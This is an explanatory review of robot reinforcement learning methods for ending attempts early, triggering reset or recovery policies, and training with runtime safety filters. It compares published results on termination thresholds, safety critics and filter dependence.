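*Stubborn* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) lets most attempts continue after a fall to give the robot practice at standing up. While the robot's height is wrong by more than 0.25 m or its orientation by more than 90 degrees, each step has a 0.5% chance of ending the attempt. Unlike in *CaT*, this chance does not depend on the size of the error.

Yang and colleagues derived the 0.5% chance of stopping at each step from the time they thought a robot needs to recover. The simulation has 50 decision steps per second, so a 4-second recovery takes 200 steps. At 0.5% per step, a robot that stays outside the limits gets an average of 200 steps before it is stopped. About 37% of such robots get longer than that, and some get much less.

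The alternative is to tolerate violations for a fixed period. Lei and colleagues end the attempt after 150 consecutive steps, or 3 seconds, outside the limits. This tolerance applies only while the robot's shoulders are far from their reference height, which indicates a fall. Otherwise, the first violation ends the attempt.

Yang and colleagues compared their random rule with a fixed window of 200 steps and with a version that had no random stopping. After training, they gave each simulated robot 40 pushes at 5 m/s while it performed one dance. A robot succeeded if it got close enough to the dance again within 20 seconds, and the table shows the results for two definitions of "close enough".

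| Training rule | Recovered to within 0.15 m | Recovered to within 0.25 m |
|---|---|---|
| No random stopping | 55.0% | 62.5% |
| 0.5% chance per step | 90.0% | 100% |
| Fixed window of 200 steps | 97.5% | 97.5% |

Both forms of tolerance did much better than the version without random stopping. Yang and colleagues do not say what that version did at the limit. Elsewhere they describe a zero probability as removing the mechanism, which suggests that this version never ended an attempt for straying. If so, the table shows that too much leniency is harmful, but it includes no strict rule for comparison. The two tolerant rules differ by at most three pushes out of 40, too few to rank them.

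Yang and colleagues prefer the random rule because the robot trained with the fixed window sometimes stood still while the reference went through a difficult passage, then rejoined the dance. The first 199 steps outside the limits could not end the attempt, so the robot could skip the hard part if it returned in time. Under the random rule, one second outside the limits carries a 22% chance of ending the attempt. This explanation is convincing, but Yang and colleagues observed the skipping in recordings and did not measure how often each robot did it.

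They also trained versions with different probabilities of stopping and measured how closely each followed the reference. The average error in the position of the body parts was 48.9 mm at 0.5% per step, 50.7 mm at 1% and 52.5 mm at 5%. The tenfold increase in probability cut the average tolerance from 4 seconds to 0.4 but raised the error by only about 7%. With no chance of stopping, the error was 56.3 mm. The exact probability seems to matter little between 0.5% and 5%, but the test did not include a version that always stopped at the limit, and it measured tracking rather than recovery.

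Lei and colleagues tested immediate stopping with a robot that started its attempts from random fallen poses. Without any tolerance, every attempt ended after a single step, so the robot could not learn anything. With 3 seconds of tolerance, attempts lasted about 150 of a possible 500 steps, which is the length of the tolerance, because the robot never stood up and followed the motion.

Training succeeded only when some attempts started from a fall and others from the reference motion. Robots trained this way lasted the full 500 steps and followed the motion about as accurately as a robot trained only to track it. The tolerance period is therefore necessary for learning to recover from these falls, but it is not enough by itself. Learning the additional skill also made training more than six times as long, at about 16,000 rounds compared with 2,500.

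### Practising the parts that fail

A termination also shows where in the motion a robot has difficulty, and Liao and colleagues use this to choose where the next attempt begins. They divide a motion into one-second segments and record how often each is linked to a failure. Attempts then start more often in the segments with more failures and in the seconds just before them, because the mistake that causes a fall usually comes before the fall. For example, if all failures were linked to second 12, and each earlier second got a fifth less weight than the one after it, a three-second span would give 41% of starts to second 12, 33% to second 11 and 26% to second 10. They add some starts spread evenly across the motion so that the robot does not forget the easy parts.

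This method cut the training needed for the Ronaldo celebration from 3,000 rounds to 1,500, and for a balancing exercise from 2,800 to 1,800. The robot learned three longer motions in 8,000 to 10,000 rounds with the method, but could not complete them after 30,000 rounds without it, stalling at a cartwheel, a spinning jump and a difficult balance. The experiment shows that a robot can learn a hard passage under a fixed termination threshold if enough attempts start in that passage or just before it. It does not show which threshold is best, because it compared ways of choosing the starting point and left the threshold unchanged.

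Li and colleagues found a smaller benefit from a similar method. In the simulator used for training, the method raised the success rate from 92% to 97% on general movements and from 62% to 72% on kung fu. They do not state how many attempts these rates cover.

Such methods rely on terminations to show where the motion is difficult. Yang and colleagues point out that when stopping is partly random, an attempt may end in an easy passage or continue through a hard one. They therefore choose starting points by the average tracking error, although this reduced the error in joint angles by only about 1%. Lei and colleagues describe a different problem with faulty reference motions. If a robot keeps failing at a physically impossible mid-air pose, restarting it there teaches it nothing. They favour slow moments in the reference as starting points instead, and in a backflip test their robot began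 to sustain longer attempts earlier in training.

### The bias from scoring only part of an attempt

Using the termination threshold to evaluate a finished policy can also mislead researchers. They usually measure quality by the average distance from the reference over an attempt. If the evaluation stops whenever the robot strays too far, a policy that fails early is scored only on the beginning. *HIGenNTO* (Jayanti, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2026) points out that the beginning of a motion is often easy, so the score makes a bad policy look good.

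Suppose a 10-second motion has 4 easy seconds followed by 6 hard ones. Policy A averages 3 cm of error in the easy part and then falls. Policy B averages 3 cm in the easy part and 8 cm in the hard part, but completes the motion. If the evaluation stops when A falls, A's average error is 3 cm and B's is 6 cm, so the policy that fell appears twice as accurate. If the evaluation continues and A lies 60 cm from the reference for the remaining 6 seconds, its average error rises to about 37 cm.

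Jayanti and colleagues trained humanoids to climb stairs, sit on chairs and carry boxes. During training, they stopped an attempt if the robot's base was more than 0.5 m from the reference, if an ankle or wrist was more than 0.25 m away, or if certain other conditions were met. During evaluation, they recorded when these conditions occurred but let every attempt run to the end. They explain the bias that comes from stopping evaluation attempts early but don't measure its size, so it is unclear how much it has distorted published comparisons.

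Average joint-angle error can be misleading even when every attempt runs to the end. Jayanti and colleagues also tested SONIC, a general-purpose policy that copies reference motions but cannot see its surroundings. When the task was to lift a box onto a table, SONIC's joint angles were off by 0.10 radians on average, compared with 0.30 for the policy trained on the task. Yet SONIC never succeeded, while the other policy succeeded 71% of the time. SONIC made roughly the right movements, but on average about half a metre from where it should have been. Joint-angle error was also misleading in Yang and colleagues' tests, where the version that was never stopped early had the lowest error. They attribute this to the robot replacing hard passages with easier movements.

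A success rate also depends on the evaluator's threshold. In Yang and colleagues' push test, the robot trained with random stopping recovered less often than the one trained with a fixed window under the 0.15 m standard, but more often under the 0.25 m standard. Recovery times can mislead too, because researchers usually average them over successful attempts only, so a policy that recovered only from the easiest falls could have a very short average time. Lei and colleagues report that their robot stands up in 0.69 seconds on average, faster than five other methods, but their comparison doesn't include failure rates.

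## Learned triggers that hand control to a reset or recovery policy

A simulated humanoid can return to its starting pose instantly, but when a real robot knocks its work onto the floor, a person usually has to put it back. Roboticists call a reset that the robot cannot do itself a hard reset, and learning stops while the robot waits for one. An abort threshold can avoid some hard resets if the robot turns back while it still can. The robot needs an estimate of whether it can still return to its starting state, and a second policy to take it there. In most of the methods below, a neural network learns the estimate from experience.

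### How Leave No Trace decides when to turn back

Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, trained two policies that take turns. The forward policy learns the task. The reset policy learns to return the robot to a starting state and earns more reward the closer it gets. For a running robot, that means standing upright near the place where it began. Training then goes as follows:

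1. The forward policy proposes an action.
2. The reset policy's value function estimates how much reset reward would follow from that action.
3. If the estimate is at least *Q*min, the robot carries out the action, and the forward policy learns from the result and proposes another.
4. If the estimate is below *Q*min, the robot aborts. It does not take the proposed action, and the reset policy takes control.
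5. The reset policy tries to bring the robot back, and learns from the attempt.
6. If the last *N* attempts have all failed to reach a starting state, a person performs a hard reset.

A higher *Q*min is stricter. If the reset policy earns 1 for a successful return and 0 otherwise, its value is the probability of a successful return, so a *Q*min of 0.4 blocks any action that leaves less than a 40% chance of returning. In the tasks with simulated robots, the reset reward is between 0 and 1 at every step, and each step counts 1% less than the one before. The values therefore run from 0 to 100, where 10 is a lenient threshold and 80 is a strict one.

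With the same *Q*min, the robot can go further as training continues, because a better reset policy can return from more places. Eysenbach and colleagues used this to teach a robot to put a peg in a hole. They started with the peg already inserted and made removal the forward task and insertion the reset. At first the robot aborted when the peg was barely out of the hole. As insertion improved, the robot moved the peg further away before aborting, so the practice became harder. A learner that always started with the peg outside never solved the task.

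### What stricter settings of *Q*min did

Eysenbach and colleagues first varied the abort threshold, *Q*min, in a small gridworld with some squares that the agent cannot leave without a hard reset. Raising *Q*min from 0, which hardly ever causes an abort, to 0.4 cut hard resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps the agent needed to solve the task.

They repeated the test with a simulated arm that pushes a puck to a target and can knock it out of reach. Raising *Q*min to 80 reduced hard resets by 33%, and the arm still learned to earn nearly the same reward. Stricter settings also reduced hard resets for the cliff cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner on a 14-metre cliff.

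The figure they give for the cheetah is hard to interpret. They write that a threshold of 10 prevented 69% of the "early aborts" that the status quo, their name for ordinary training with a hard reset after every episode, would have performed. Ordinary training has no early aborts, so they presumably mean hard resets. A separate comparison is consistent with this reading. When the cheetah had two attempts at returning before each hard reset, instead of one, it needed about a tenth as many hard resets as the status quo.

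Both cheetah figures compare the whole method with training that has no reset policy, so they don't isolate the effect of the threshold. The cheetah also ended with a much higher reward than under ordinary training. Falling off the cliff did not end an episode here, so an ordinary learner spent the rest of the episode at the bottom. The aborts avoided this wasted experience, as early termination did in Sun and colleagues' locomotion tasks.

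A second threshold, the number of reset attempts *N*, determines when the robot gives up and calls for help. With one attempt, the puck-pushing arm needed 64% fewer hard resets than the status quo. Allowing four attempts reduced hard resets by a further factor of 2.5, to about 14% of the status quo, but also lowered the reward by up to a quarter. Extra attempts waste time if the puck is out of reach.

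All of these experiments took place in simulation, with five runs per setting for the robots and ten for the gridworld. For the robots, Eysenbach and colleagues report medians over only the runs that solved the task. This excludes any runs that failed because of a threshold, although in most experiments every run succeeded. They also count all hard resets equally, while acknowledging that breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach. In the cost rule's terms, *H* varies between failures while *Q*min stays the same.

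Each attempt takes time and causes wear, even when it doesn't end in a hard reset. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) points out that methods of this kind do not account for either when selecting what to try next. When an abort saves a person a trip to the robot, the robot must still travel back to the start.

A recent test also casts doubt on whether large modern policies can easily learn to reset. *CRONOS* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) trained robot policies from a large pretrained model of images, language and actions. The simulated robot moved objects between places on a table, and the scene returned to its starting layout only once every 32 tasks. Objects drifted out of reach, and the success rate was 14%. Teaching the policy to put objects back, in the style of Leave No Trace, did no better. A simple script that reset the scene whenever an object was off the table or out of reach raised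 the success rate to 64%.

Wu and colleagues explain that putting an object back is as hard to learn as the original task, and that the robot can lose the object while practising. The script was still best when every method had the same budget of 1,000 resets. However, it acts after an object is lost, and on a real robot a person would have to do that work. The test concerns the learned reset rather than *Q*min, but a reset policy that rarely succeeds also leaves little for the threshold to measure.

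### Optimistic, realist and pessimistic aborts

A value function can be badly wrong about situations that it has never encountered. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore trained several networks from different random starting points, five in the gridworld and usually 20 for the robots, and used their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. They compared three rules:

- an optimistic agent aborts only if every estimate is below *Q*min
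- a realist agent aborts if the average is below *Q*min
- a pessimistic agent aborts if any estimate is below *Q*min.

Suppose the five estimates for an action are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and *Q*min is 0.4. The average is 0.36, so the realist and pessimistic agents abort while the optimistic one goes ahead.

In the gridworld, only the optimistic agent explored efficiently. The other two failed to solve the task when *Q*min was too high. This is probably because the gridworld agent stores a separate value for each square and action, and corrects it only by trying that action. If the first guess is too low, the agent never tries the action or learns that it is safe. The optimistic agent tries an action if just one of the five guesses is high enough.

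The choice of rule made little difference in the robot tasks. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that value functions may generalise better there, so a successful return from one position also raises the estimates for nearby positions. An action can then become permissible before the robot has tried it.

The 20 networks' ratings probably also agreed most of the time. If their errors had been independent, and each network had a 10% chance of wrongly rating a safe action below *Q*min, the pessimistic agent would have blocked that action 88% of the time and could hardly have learned anything. Using several networks mattered more than how the agent combined them. With a single network, the puck-pushing arm failed to learn and still needed many hard resets.

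### Recovery RL and its risk limit

A robot that gets too close to an obstacle can often back away without returning to the start. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) replaced the reset policy with a recovery policy, whose only task is to bring the robot back to safety. A safety critic estimates the risk of each action the task policy proposes. If the estimate exceeds a limit, the recovery policy acts instead until the task policy proposes an action within the limit.

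The critic does not estimate the plain probability of a violation, because it gives less weight to distant ones. If the first violation would come *k* steps after an action, the action's risk is

*E*[*γᵏ*],

where *E* is the average over possible outcomes, *γ* is a discount between 0 and 1, and an outcome without a violation counts as zero. A collision that is certain to happen in five steps has a risk of 0.33 if *γ* is 0.8, but only 0.05 if *γ* is 0.55. The same limit can therefore be strict with one discount and lenient with another.

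Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned both numbers separately for each task, and the table gives a selection. The fourth column, calculated from the formula, shows how many steps before an inevitable violation a perfect critic would trigger recovery. The last column gives the share of actual violations that occurred while the recovery policy was already in control.

| Task | *γ* | Risk limit | Steps of warning | Violations during recovery |
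|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.5 | 0.15 | 2 | 86% |
| Maze seen through a camera | 0.6 | 0.05 | 5 | 58% |
| Lifting a block out of a group | 0.85 | 0.35 | 6 | 98% |
| The same, with a moving obstacle | 0.85 | 0.25 | 8 | 27% |
| Physical robot avoiding obstacles | 0.55 | 0.05 | 5 | 0% |

When the robot lifted a block without a moving obstacle, nearly all violations came after the critic had already triggered recovery. Either the recovery policy failed or the trigger came too late. A stricter limit might help only if the trigger came too late. On the physical robot, every violation was a missed abort, because the estimated risk never exceeded even a limit of 0.05. Thananjeyan and colleagues conclude that the critic's quality was the bottleneck there.

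Thananjeyan and colleagues tested how sensitive their method is to its settings on the block-lifting task, with ten runs for each setting. With the discount fixed, the robot had few violations and kept its performance over a range of risk limits. Methods that subtract a penalty from the reward were more sensitive to the size of the penalty. They tuned every method for the highest ratio of successes to violations, adding 1 to each count to avoid dividing by zero. This ratio can conceal the amount of harm, since 200 successes with 20 violations score about 9.6, close to the 10.5 for 20 successes with one violation. A designer who tuned the risk limit this way on real hardware would also have to accept violations during the tuning.

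The physical test of Recovery RL used the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot with delicate and expensive arms. The robot had to move the tip of an arm to within 2 mm of a target without touching plastic obstacles, using only a camera image. Over three runs, Recovery RL had about three times the success-to-violation ratio of the next best method, compared with 2 to 20 times in simulation. On the robot, it was generally more successful and safer than an unconstrained learner and one that adjusted a penalty during training.

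### When to hand control back

Recovery RL's rule can return control to the learner after a single step. If the learner then repeats the action that triggered the recovery policy, that policy immediately takes over again.

Wang, Yuan and Ren (2023), in *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that a simulated robot could get stuck when an obstacle lay directly between it and its target. The task policy drove the robot forward and the recovery policy drove it back, so it moved to and fro at the edge of the danger zone, sometimes even after training was complete. Wang and colleagues added a reward for agreeing with the recovery policy in risky places. When they later switched the recovery policy off, robots trained with this reward had 28% to 46% lower safety costs and about 5% less task reward than robots trained without it.

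In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) instead changed the rule for returning control to the learner. Their recovery policy steadies a four-legged robot when its height, tilt, sideways speed or rate of roll passes a fixed limit, such as a tilt of about 15 degrees. They argue that handing control back as soon as the robot is inside the limits causes frequent switching, which hinders exploration. Under their rule, the learner regains control only if an approximate model of the robot's motion predicts that the robot would stay inside the limits for the next *w* steps of 0.016 seconds each.

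They tested the rule in simulation on the catwalk, a gait that keeps the left and right feet close together and makes the robot less stable. They also tried stricter triggers, which lowered the limits on sideways speed and roll rate by a quarter or a half. The table gives averages over five runs, and with the default setting the robot fell in 335 of 13,600 training attempts (2.5%).

| Setting | Falls | Uses of recovery | Reward |
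|---|---|---|---|
| *w* = 0 (hand back at once) | 551 | 106,280 | 1,517 |
| *w* = 5 | 548 | 104,532 | 1,677 |
| *w* = 10 (default) | 335 | 116,155 | 1,575 |
| *w* = 15 | 299 | 157,285 | 1,506 |
| *w* = 20 | 204 | 194,198 | 1,433 |
| Default *w*, limits reduced by a quarter | 313 | 141,488 | 1,525 |
| Default *w*, limits reduced by a half | 275 | 246,651 | 677 |
| Recovery RL | 603 | 485,633 | 894 |

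Doubling *w* from 10 to 20 reduced falls by 39% and reward by 9%. Halving the limits reduced falls by 18% and reward by 57%. The number of falls varied so much between runs that the 18% reduction could be due to chance, but the loss of reward is clear. For this robot, then, waiting longer before returning control prevented falls with much less loss of reward than taking control earlier.

The results give less support to the claim about exploration. Handing control back at once produced about as much reward as the default, and the recovery policy acted slightly less often. The new rule's main benefit was fewer falls.

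Yang and colleagues then trained a real 12.7 kg robot. It did not fall during 45 minutes of learning an energy-saving gait or 29 minutes of learning the catwalk. It fell fewer than five times in 28 minutes of learning to balance on two legs, which it had already practised in simulation. These times exclude changing batteries and moving the robot back into position. The share of steps under the recovery policy dropped from 20% to almost zero for the energy-saving gait, but only from 82.5% to 67.5% for balancing.

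The predictive rule took too long to compute for use on the real robot, so the recovery policy kept control for a fixed one second each time. The hardware results therefore show that a fixed delay can work well, but the evidence for the predictive rule comes only from simulation.

### How a takeover distorts learning

When the recovery policy acts, the robot's experience no longer matches the learner's choices. Suppose a learner proposes to drive into a wall and the recovery policy backs away. If the learner receives only a record of the robot backing away, it learns nothing about its own proposal and may keep making it. Thananjeyan and colleagues solved this by relabelling the record so the learner treats backing away as the result of its own proposal. Without relabelling, their robot rarely completed the task.

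Relabelling suits algorithms that can learn from any stored experience. Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, argue that it biases PPO, a common algorithm designed to learn from data generated by the policy it is improving, because the relabelled actions shift each update towards the recovery policy's behaviour. SafeExplorer leaves the recovery steps out of the policy update but still counts their consequences, so a failed recovery lowers the estimated value of the action that led to it. The learner also imitates the recovery policy, but only where the recovery succeeded.

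On three simulated robots, with ten runs each, SafeExplorer had 21 to 255 times fewer falls than PPO without a recovery policy, and earned at least as much reward. These counts depend on already having a working recovery policy. The hardest case was Ant, a four-legged robot, where 8.7% of recoveries ended in a fall. SafeExplorer reached the target reward in every run, while the five other methods never did.

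Under the cost rule, a fallback that fails 8.7% of the time should raise the abort threshold by only about 10%. But a cautious trigger fires often, and at that failure rate a thousand recoveries would produce about 87 falls. So the robot needs to learn to avoid situations that require recovery, instead of relying on the recovery policy.

Daneshmand and colleagues also change the threshold during training. At first, the recovery policy takes over if the robot moves more than slightly away from an upright stance, and the permitted region then widens steadily. On Ant, this schedule earned more reward than a constant region or two other schedules. Gao and colleagues did the opposite with their humanoid, starting with a loose threshold and making it stricter. The two approaches are compatible because stopping the humanoid ended its practice, while Ant continues its attempt after a successful recovery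 and so loses less experience to an early takeover.

### A critic needs failures to learn from

In *MESA*, Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) point out that a robot must see enough unsafe behaviour to train a safety critic, but the more of it the robot produces, the more it is exposed to the harm the critic is meant to prevent. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge the same limit, since their agent cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state, or a similar one, and needed a hard reset.

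One way around this is to collect failures on purpose, under supervision. Before training, Thananjeyan and colleagues repeatedly steered their surgical robot towards the nearest obstacle. Of the 6,000 recorded steps, 649 involved a violation. In the simulated block-lifting task, the method performed far worse without such data. Performance dropped much less when the critic and the recovery policy learned from prior data but stopped learning once the task began. As few as 1,000 recorded steps were enough for good performance, but fewer steps gave worse results.

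These recordings come from deliberate mistakes, which may differ from the learner's own. A critic trained on them can be too strict in situations that a reasonable learner would handle easily. Luo and colleagues consider this desirable, because the critic blocks violations at first and becomes less pessimistic as it learns how the task policy behaves. Their own method starts with recordings of similar machines with different dynamics, then adapts the critic using 10 to 100 times less data from the new machine. In simulation, it reduced violations by up to half.

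A robot with a poor critic can fall more often even though its recovery policy intervenes more. Yang and colleagues trained Recovery RL's critic in simulation on a policy that tried to cause as many violations as possible. In the simulated catwalk, the recovery policy then acted about four times as often as under their own method, yet the robot fell 603 times instead of 335, presumably because many of the interventions were in the wrong places.

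When Yang and colleagues tested a rival method on the real robot, its critic gave the recovery policy control of 75.6% of the steps before the first policy update, compared with 6.8% under their own trigger. Neither method had a fall in that period, so the extra interventions had no visible benefit. The rival method was tested in Yang and colleagues' own set-up, and its number of interventions in simulation varied greatly between runs. Even so, a designer who saw only the high intervention rate could easily have mistaken this critic for a very safe one.

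Changing the risk limit does not correct such a critic, because a stricter limit blocks even more safe actions and a looser one allows more of the dangerous actions whose risk the critic underestimates. The choice of training data can matter more. Wang and colleagues found that a critic trained on random movement gave more reward and fewer violations than one trained on the recovery policy's own behaviour. In their maps of estimated risk around an obstacle, only the first critic's estimates fell steadily with distance.

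### Separate limits for risk and uncertainty

A critic can give an action a low risk estimate even if it was trained on no similar actions. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) therefore uses a critic that estimates both the risk of each proposed action and how uncertain that estimate is. A single network produces both numbers, which avoids the delay of running several networks. The recovery policy takes over if either number reaches its limit.

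The network's output describes a whole distribution of possible risks. Its uncertainty is

*β*/(*ν*(*α* − 1)),

where *ν* measures how much evidence supports the estimate, and *α* and *β* describe how widely the outcomes are spread. If *α* and *β* stay the same, twice the evidence halves the uncertainty. Shithil and Liu checked that the measure behaves this way by training critics on 20, 100 and 200 recorded failures from one region, where a robot gets stuck between two ports on a circuit board. The uncertainty in that region fell each time they added data.

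They set both limits before training began, using 50 successful and 50 failed attempts that the critic had not seen. They tried many pairs of limits and kept the pair that best separated safe actions from unsafe ones, excluding pairs that accepted or rejected nearly every action. For a task in which a robot arm plugs in a USB connector, the limits were 0.65 for risk and 0.45 for uncertainty.

This procedure needs only recorded data, so choosing the limits causes no new accidents. But it selects the limits that best separate failed attempts from successful ones, ignoring how much worse a damaged circuit board is than a wasted attempt. Also, half of the recorded attempts were failures. If failures are much rarer once the robot has learned the task, a larger share of its aborts will be false.

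Shithil and Liu trained a real arm on the USB task in three 3-hour sessions per method, and tested the final policy 50 times after each session. An unsafe event meant pressing too hard or entering a forbidden area of the board. All the methods with a recovery policy used the same one, trained on 200 recoveries that people performed by remote control.

| Trigger for recovery | Success rate | Unsafe events per session |
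|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 56 |
| Risk limit, ordinary critic | 68% | 35 |
| Risk limit, SEVI's critic | 66% | 32 |
| Risk and uncertainty limits, SEVI's critic | 83% | 15 |

With only a risk limit, recovery reduced unsafe events but did not improve the final policy. Adding the uncertainty limit cut unsafe events from about 11 an hour to 5 and raised the success rate by 17 percentage points. For any given action, adding a second limit can make the trigger stricter but not looser. A stricter trigger therefore helped both safety and learning here, perhaps because the extra interventions came where the critic's estimates were uncertain. There were only three sessions, but the gap is several times the variation between them.

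The uncertainty limit helped less in simulation. It reduced unsafe events by 34% in a task with stacked blocks and by 14% in one where a robot places a nut on a peg, and raised success by 4 points in each. Across all three tasks, the combined rule had 31% fewer unsafe events than an uncertainty limit alone and 24% fewer than a risk limit alone.

Shithil and Liu also raised and lowered both limits by 20%. Success rates changed by less than 5% on the USB task and less than 9% on the others, so the limits don't need to be exact for the robot to learn. But they don't report how the number of unsafe events changed, which is what the limits are meant to control.

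The critic still missed many failures in unfamiliar conditions. With the usual USB set-up, it flagged 82% of the unsafe attempts and passed 86% of the safe ones. When Shithil and Liu added new objects and rearranged the cables, it flagged only 57% of the unsafe attempts. The ordinary critic flagged 51% and raised far more false alarms. Missing 43% of failures is a serious weakness, because a measure of uncertainty should be most useful in unfamiliar conditions.

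An uncertainty limit can also keep the robot away from safe places where the critic lacks evidence, much as pessimistic aborts did in the gridworld. People can supply some of the missing evidence by recording more failures and recoveries there. SEVI returns control as soon as the learner proposes an action within both limits, and Shithil and Liu report that the robot may switch back and forth near the edge of failure early in training. They did not test a delay like the one-second hold on Yang and colleagues' walking robot.

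## Training with a safety filter that overrides the learner

A learned safety critic needs examples of failure before it can predict failures. If engineers have a good model of a machine, they can instead calculate which actions are safe. They call this approach runtime assurance. A monitor, or safety filter, checks each of the controller's actions before the machine carries it out and replaces any it classifies as unsafe. During training, the filter prevents accidents, but it also changes what the learner experiences and may do part of the job the learner was supposed to learn.

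### The region a filter protects

Suppose a small robot car drives towards a wall on a 20 m track, at up to 10 m/s. The admissible set contains every state that breaks no safety rule, which here means every combination of speed and distance at which the car is not touching the wall. Keeping the car in this set one step at a time is not enough to prevent a crash, because a car 1 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s is still in the set but will crash whatever it does.

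The filter therefore has to keep the car in a smaller region, the control-invariant set, from which at least one available action always keeps it inside. If the brakes slow the car by *b* metres per second every second, stopping from speed *v* takes *v*²/(2*b*) metres. The car is in the smaller set if its distance from the wall, *d*, satisfies

*d* ≥ *v*²/(2*b*).

With *b* = 5, a car moving at 10 m/s has to start braking at least 10 m from the wall.

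This calculation is only as good as the model behind it. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, describe a filter that also receives a limit on how far the real machine may depart from its model. The filter has to keep the machine safe for every departure within that limit. Suppose a wet floor could reduce the braking to 4, and the distance sensor could be wrong by half a metre. The rule becomes

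*d* ≥ *v*²/8 + 0.5.

At 10 m/s, the car now has to start braking 13 m from the wall. At 10 m from the wall, its highest permitted speed is now 8.7 m/s, down from 10 m/s. The learner can use 77% of all combinations of speed and distance on the track, down from 83%.

That seemingly small loss keeps the car at least half a metre from the wall at any speed, which makes a task such as pressing a button on the wall impossible. How badly a strict filter limits the learner therefore depends less on the size of the part it removes from the region than on whether the task requires that part.

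### How filters check and correct an action

An explicit filter uses a formula for the safe region, like the one above. An implicit filter simulates the proposed action followed by a backup controller, such as full braking, and allows the action if the simulated car stays safe. The simulation takes more computing, but engineers don't have to find a formula, and it is hard to find one that isn't overly conservative.

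Filters also differ in how they replace an unsafe action. A simplex filter hands control to the backup controller, so the car brakes as hard as the backup is designed to. A minimal-correction filter, which engineers call an active set-invariance filter, chooses the permitted action closest to the learner's proposal. If the learner proposes accelerating at 2 m/s² and the safety constraints require braking at 1 m/s² or more, the car brakes at 1 m/s². This correction is gentler, but it usually starts earlier, because the filter limits how quickly the machine may approach the edge of the safe region.

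### Do learners become dependent on the filter?

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 simulated agents to find out how filters affect learning. An ablation study adds or removes one part of a method at a time to measure its effect. They tested all four combinations of explicit or implicit checking with simplex or minimal correction. They also compared five ways of training:

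- no filter and no safety penalty
- no filter, but a penalty for breaking a safety limit
- a filter without a penalty
- a filter and a penalty whenever it intervenes
- a filter, with its corrected action recorded as if the learner had chosen it.

Each version used either PPO or SAC. SAC learns from stored experience and favours trying varied actions. In the two main tasks, one in 2D and one in 3D, a spacecraft starts 100 to 150 m from another and has to come within 20 m of it at less than 0.2 m/s. The filter enforces a speed limit that falls as the craft approaches, from about 0.4 m/s at 100 m. A simpler task, balancing a pendulum, used only one type of filter and four of the five training methods. This makes 88 set-ups, each run with ten random seeds.

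Hamilton and colleagues tested every trained agent 100 times with the filter on and 100 times with it off. They call an agent dependent if its reward and success rate drop significantly without the filter. The table shows how often the PPO agents docked successfully.

| Task and filter | No penalty: on | No penalty: off | Penalty: on | Penalty: off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, explicit simplex | 85% | 83% | 88% | 89% |
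| 2D, implicit simplex | 92% | 34% | 73% | 46% |
| 2D, explicit minimal correction | 96% | 23% | 93% | 80% |
| 2D, implicit minimal correction | 96% | 19% | 95% | 77% |
| 3D, explicit simplex | 60% | 55% | 94% | 93% |
| 3D, implicit simplex | 50% | 44% | 89% | 92% |
| 3D, explicit minimal correction | 68% | 54% | 89% | 89% |
| 3D, implicit minimal correction | 3% | 0% | 3% | 0% |

Some agents came to depend heavily on the filter, while others did not depend on it at all. Agents trained on two-dimensional docking with the explicit minimal-correction filter and no penalty docked 96% of the time with the filter and 23% without it. The filter had been correcting 88% of their steps. Agents trained to balance the pendulum showed no such drop, except when PPO learned from the corrected actions.

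Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with a filter always risks making the agent dependent on it, and that the random seed determines which agents become dependent. Penalizing interventions makes dependence less likely. In the docking tasks, the penalty was only 0.001 per intervention, compared with a reward of 1 for docking, and Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of larger penalties for future work.

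The agents also depended on the filter in a way the success rates don't show. In two dimensions, agents trained with the explicit simplex filter and no penalty docked almost as often with the filter off, but they broke the speed limit on 155 of about 230 steps per attempt. They had learned to reach the target but relied on the filter to keep them under the speed limit.

### Reward design against safe exploration

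A learner can explore safely with a filter and learn what to avoid from a penalty. The next table compares these methods for PPO agents and the explicit simplex filter. All results are from tests with the filter off. Violations are the average number of steps per attempt on which the agent broke a limit.

| Training | 2D: docked | 2D: violations | 3D: docked | 3D: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
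| Neither filter nor penalty | 47% | 132 | 23% | 154 |
| Penalty only | 68% | 1.1 | 89% | 0.9 |
| Filter only | 83% | 155 | 55% | 134 |
| Filter and penalty | 89% | 1.2 | 93% | 1.0 |
| Filter, corrected actions recorded | 0% | 18 | 0% | 15 |

The penalty cut violations by more than 99%, with or without a filter. The filter alone had little effect on violations but made the agents dock more often. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that reward design generally matters more than safe exploration. Across all their experiments, training with only a penalty was consistently among the best methods. They recommend combining a filter with a penalty if the learner must also stay safe during training, because an agent that learns from penalties alone has to break the limits to discover them.

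Recording the corrected actions nearly always ruined PPO's learning, which fits Daneshmand and colleagues' argument that relabelled actions bias PPO. The docking agents in the last row had few violations only because their attempts ended within about 20 steps. They were over the limit on nearly all of those steps.

Hamilton and colleagues also conclude that PPO benefits more from a filter than SAC does. The docking results are weak evidence for this, because the task designers chose the rewards with PPO in mind and SAC rarely docked under any method.

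### Which filter helps learning most

Hamilton and colleagues rank the explicit simplex filter first because agents trained with it performed well and did not need it after training. They suggest that a simplex filter does not intervene until the last moment, so the learner collects more varied experience. A minimal-correction filter steers the learner away from the safety boundary earlier and more often.

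The number of interventions supports this explanation. Agents trained with only a penalty broke the two-dimensional speed limit on about one step per attempt. When Hamilton and colleagues tested such agents with a filter, the explicit simplex filter also intervened on about one step per attempt. The explicit minimal-correction filter intervened on 135 steps per attempt, so most of its corrections were probably unnecessary.

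The ranking is less certain. Agents trained with only a penalty had no filter during training, so their success rate without one should not depend on which filter the set-up was meant to test. Yet it ranged from 68% to 93% across the four two-dimensional set-ups. Differences of 10 or 20 points between filters could therefore be chance, although the drop from 96% to 23% is too large to dismiss.

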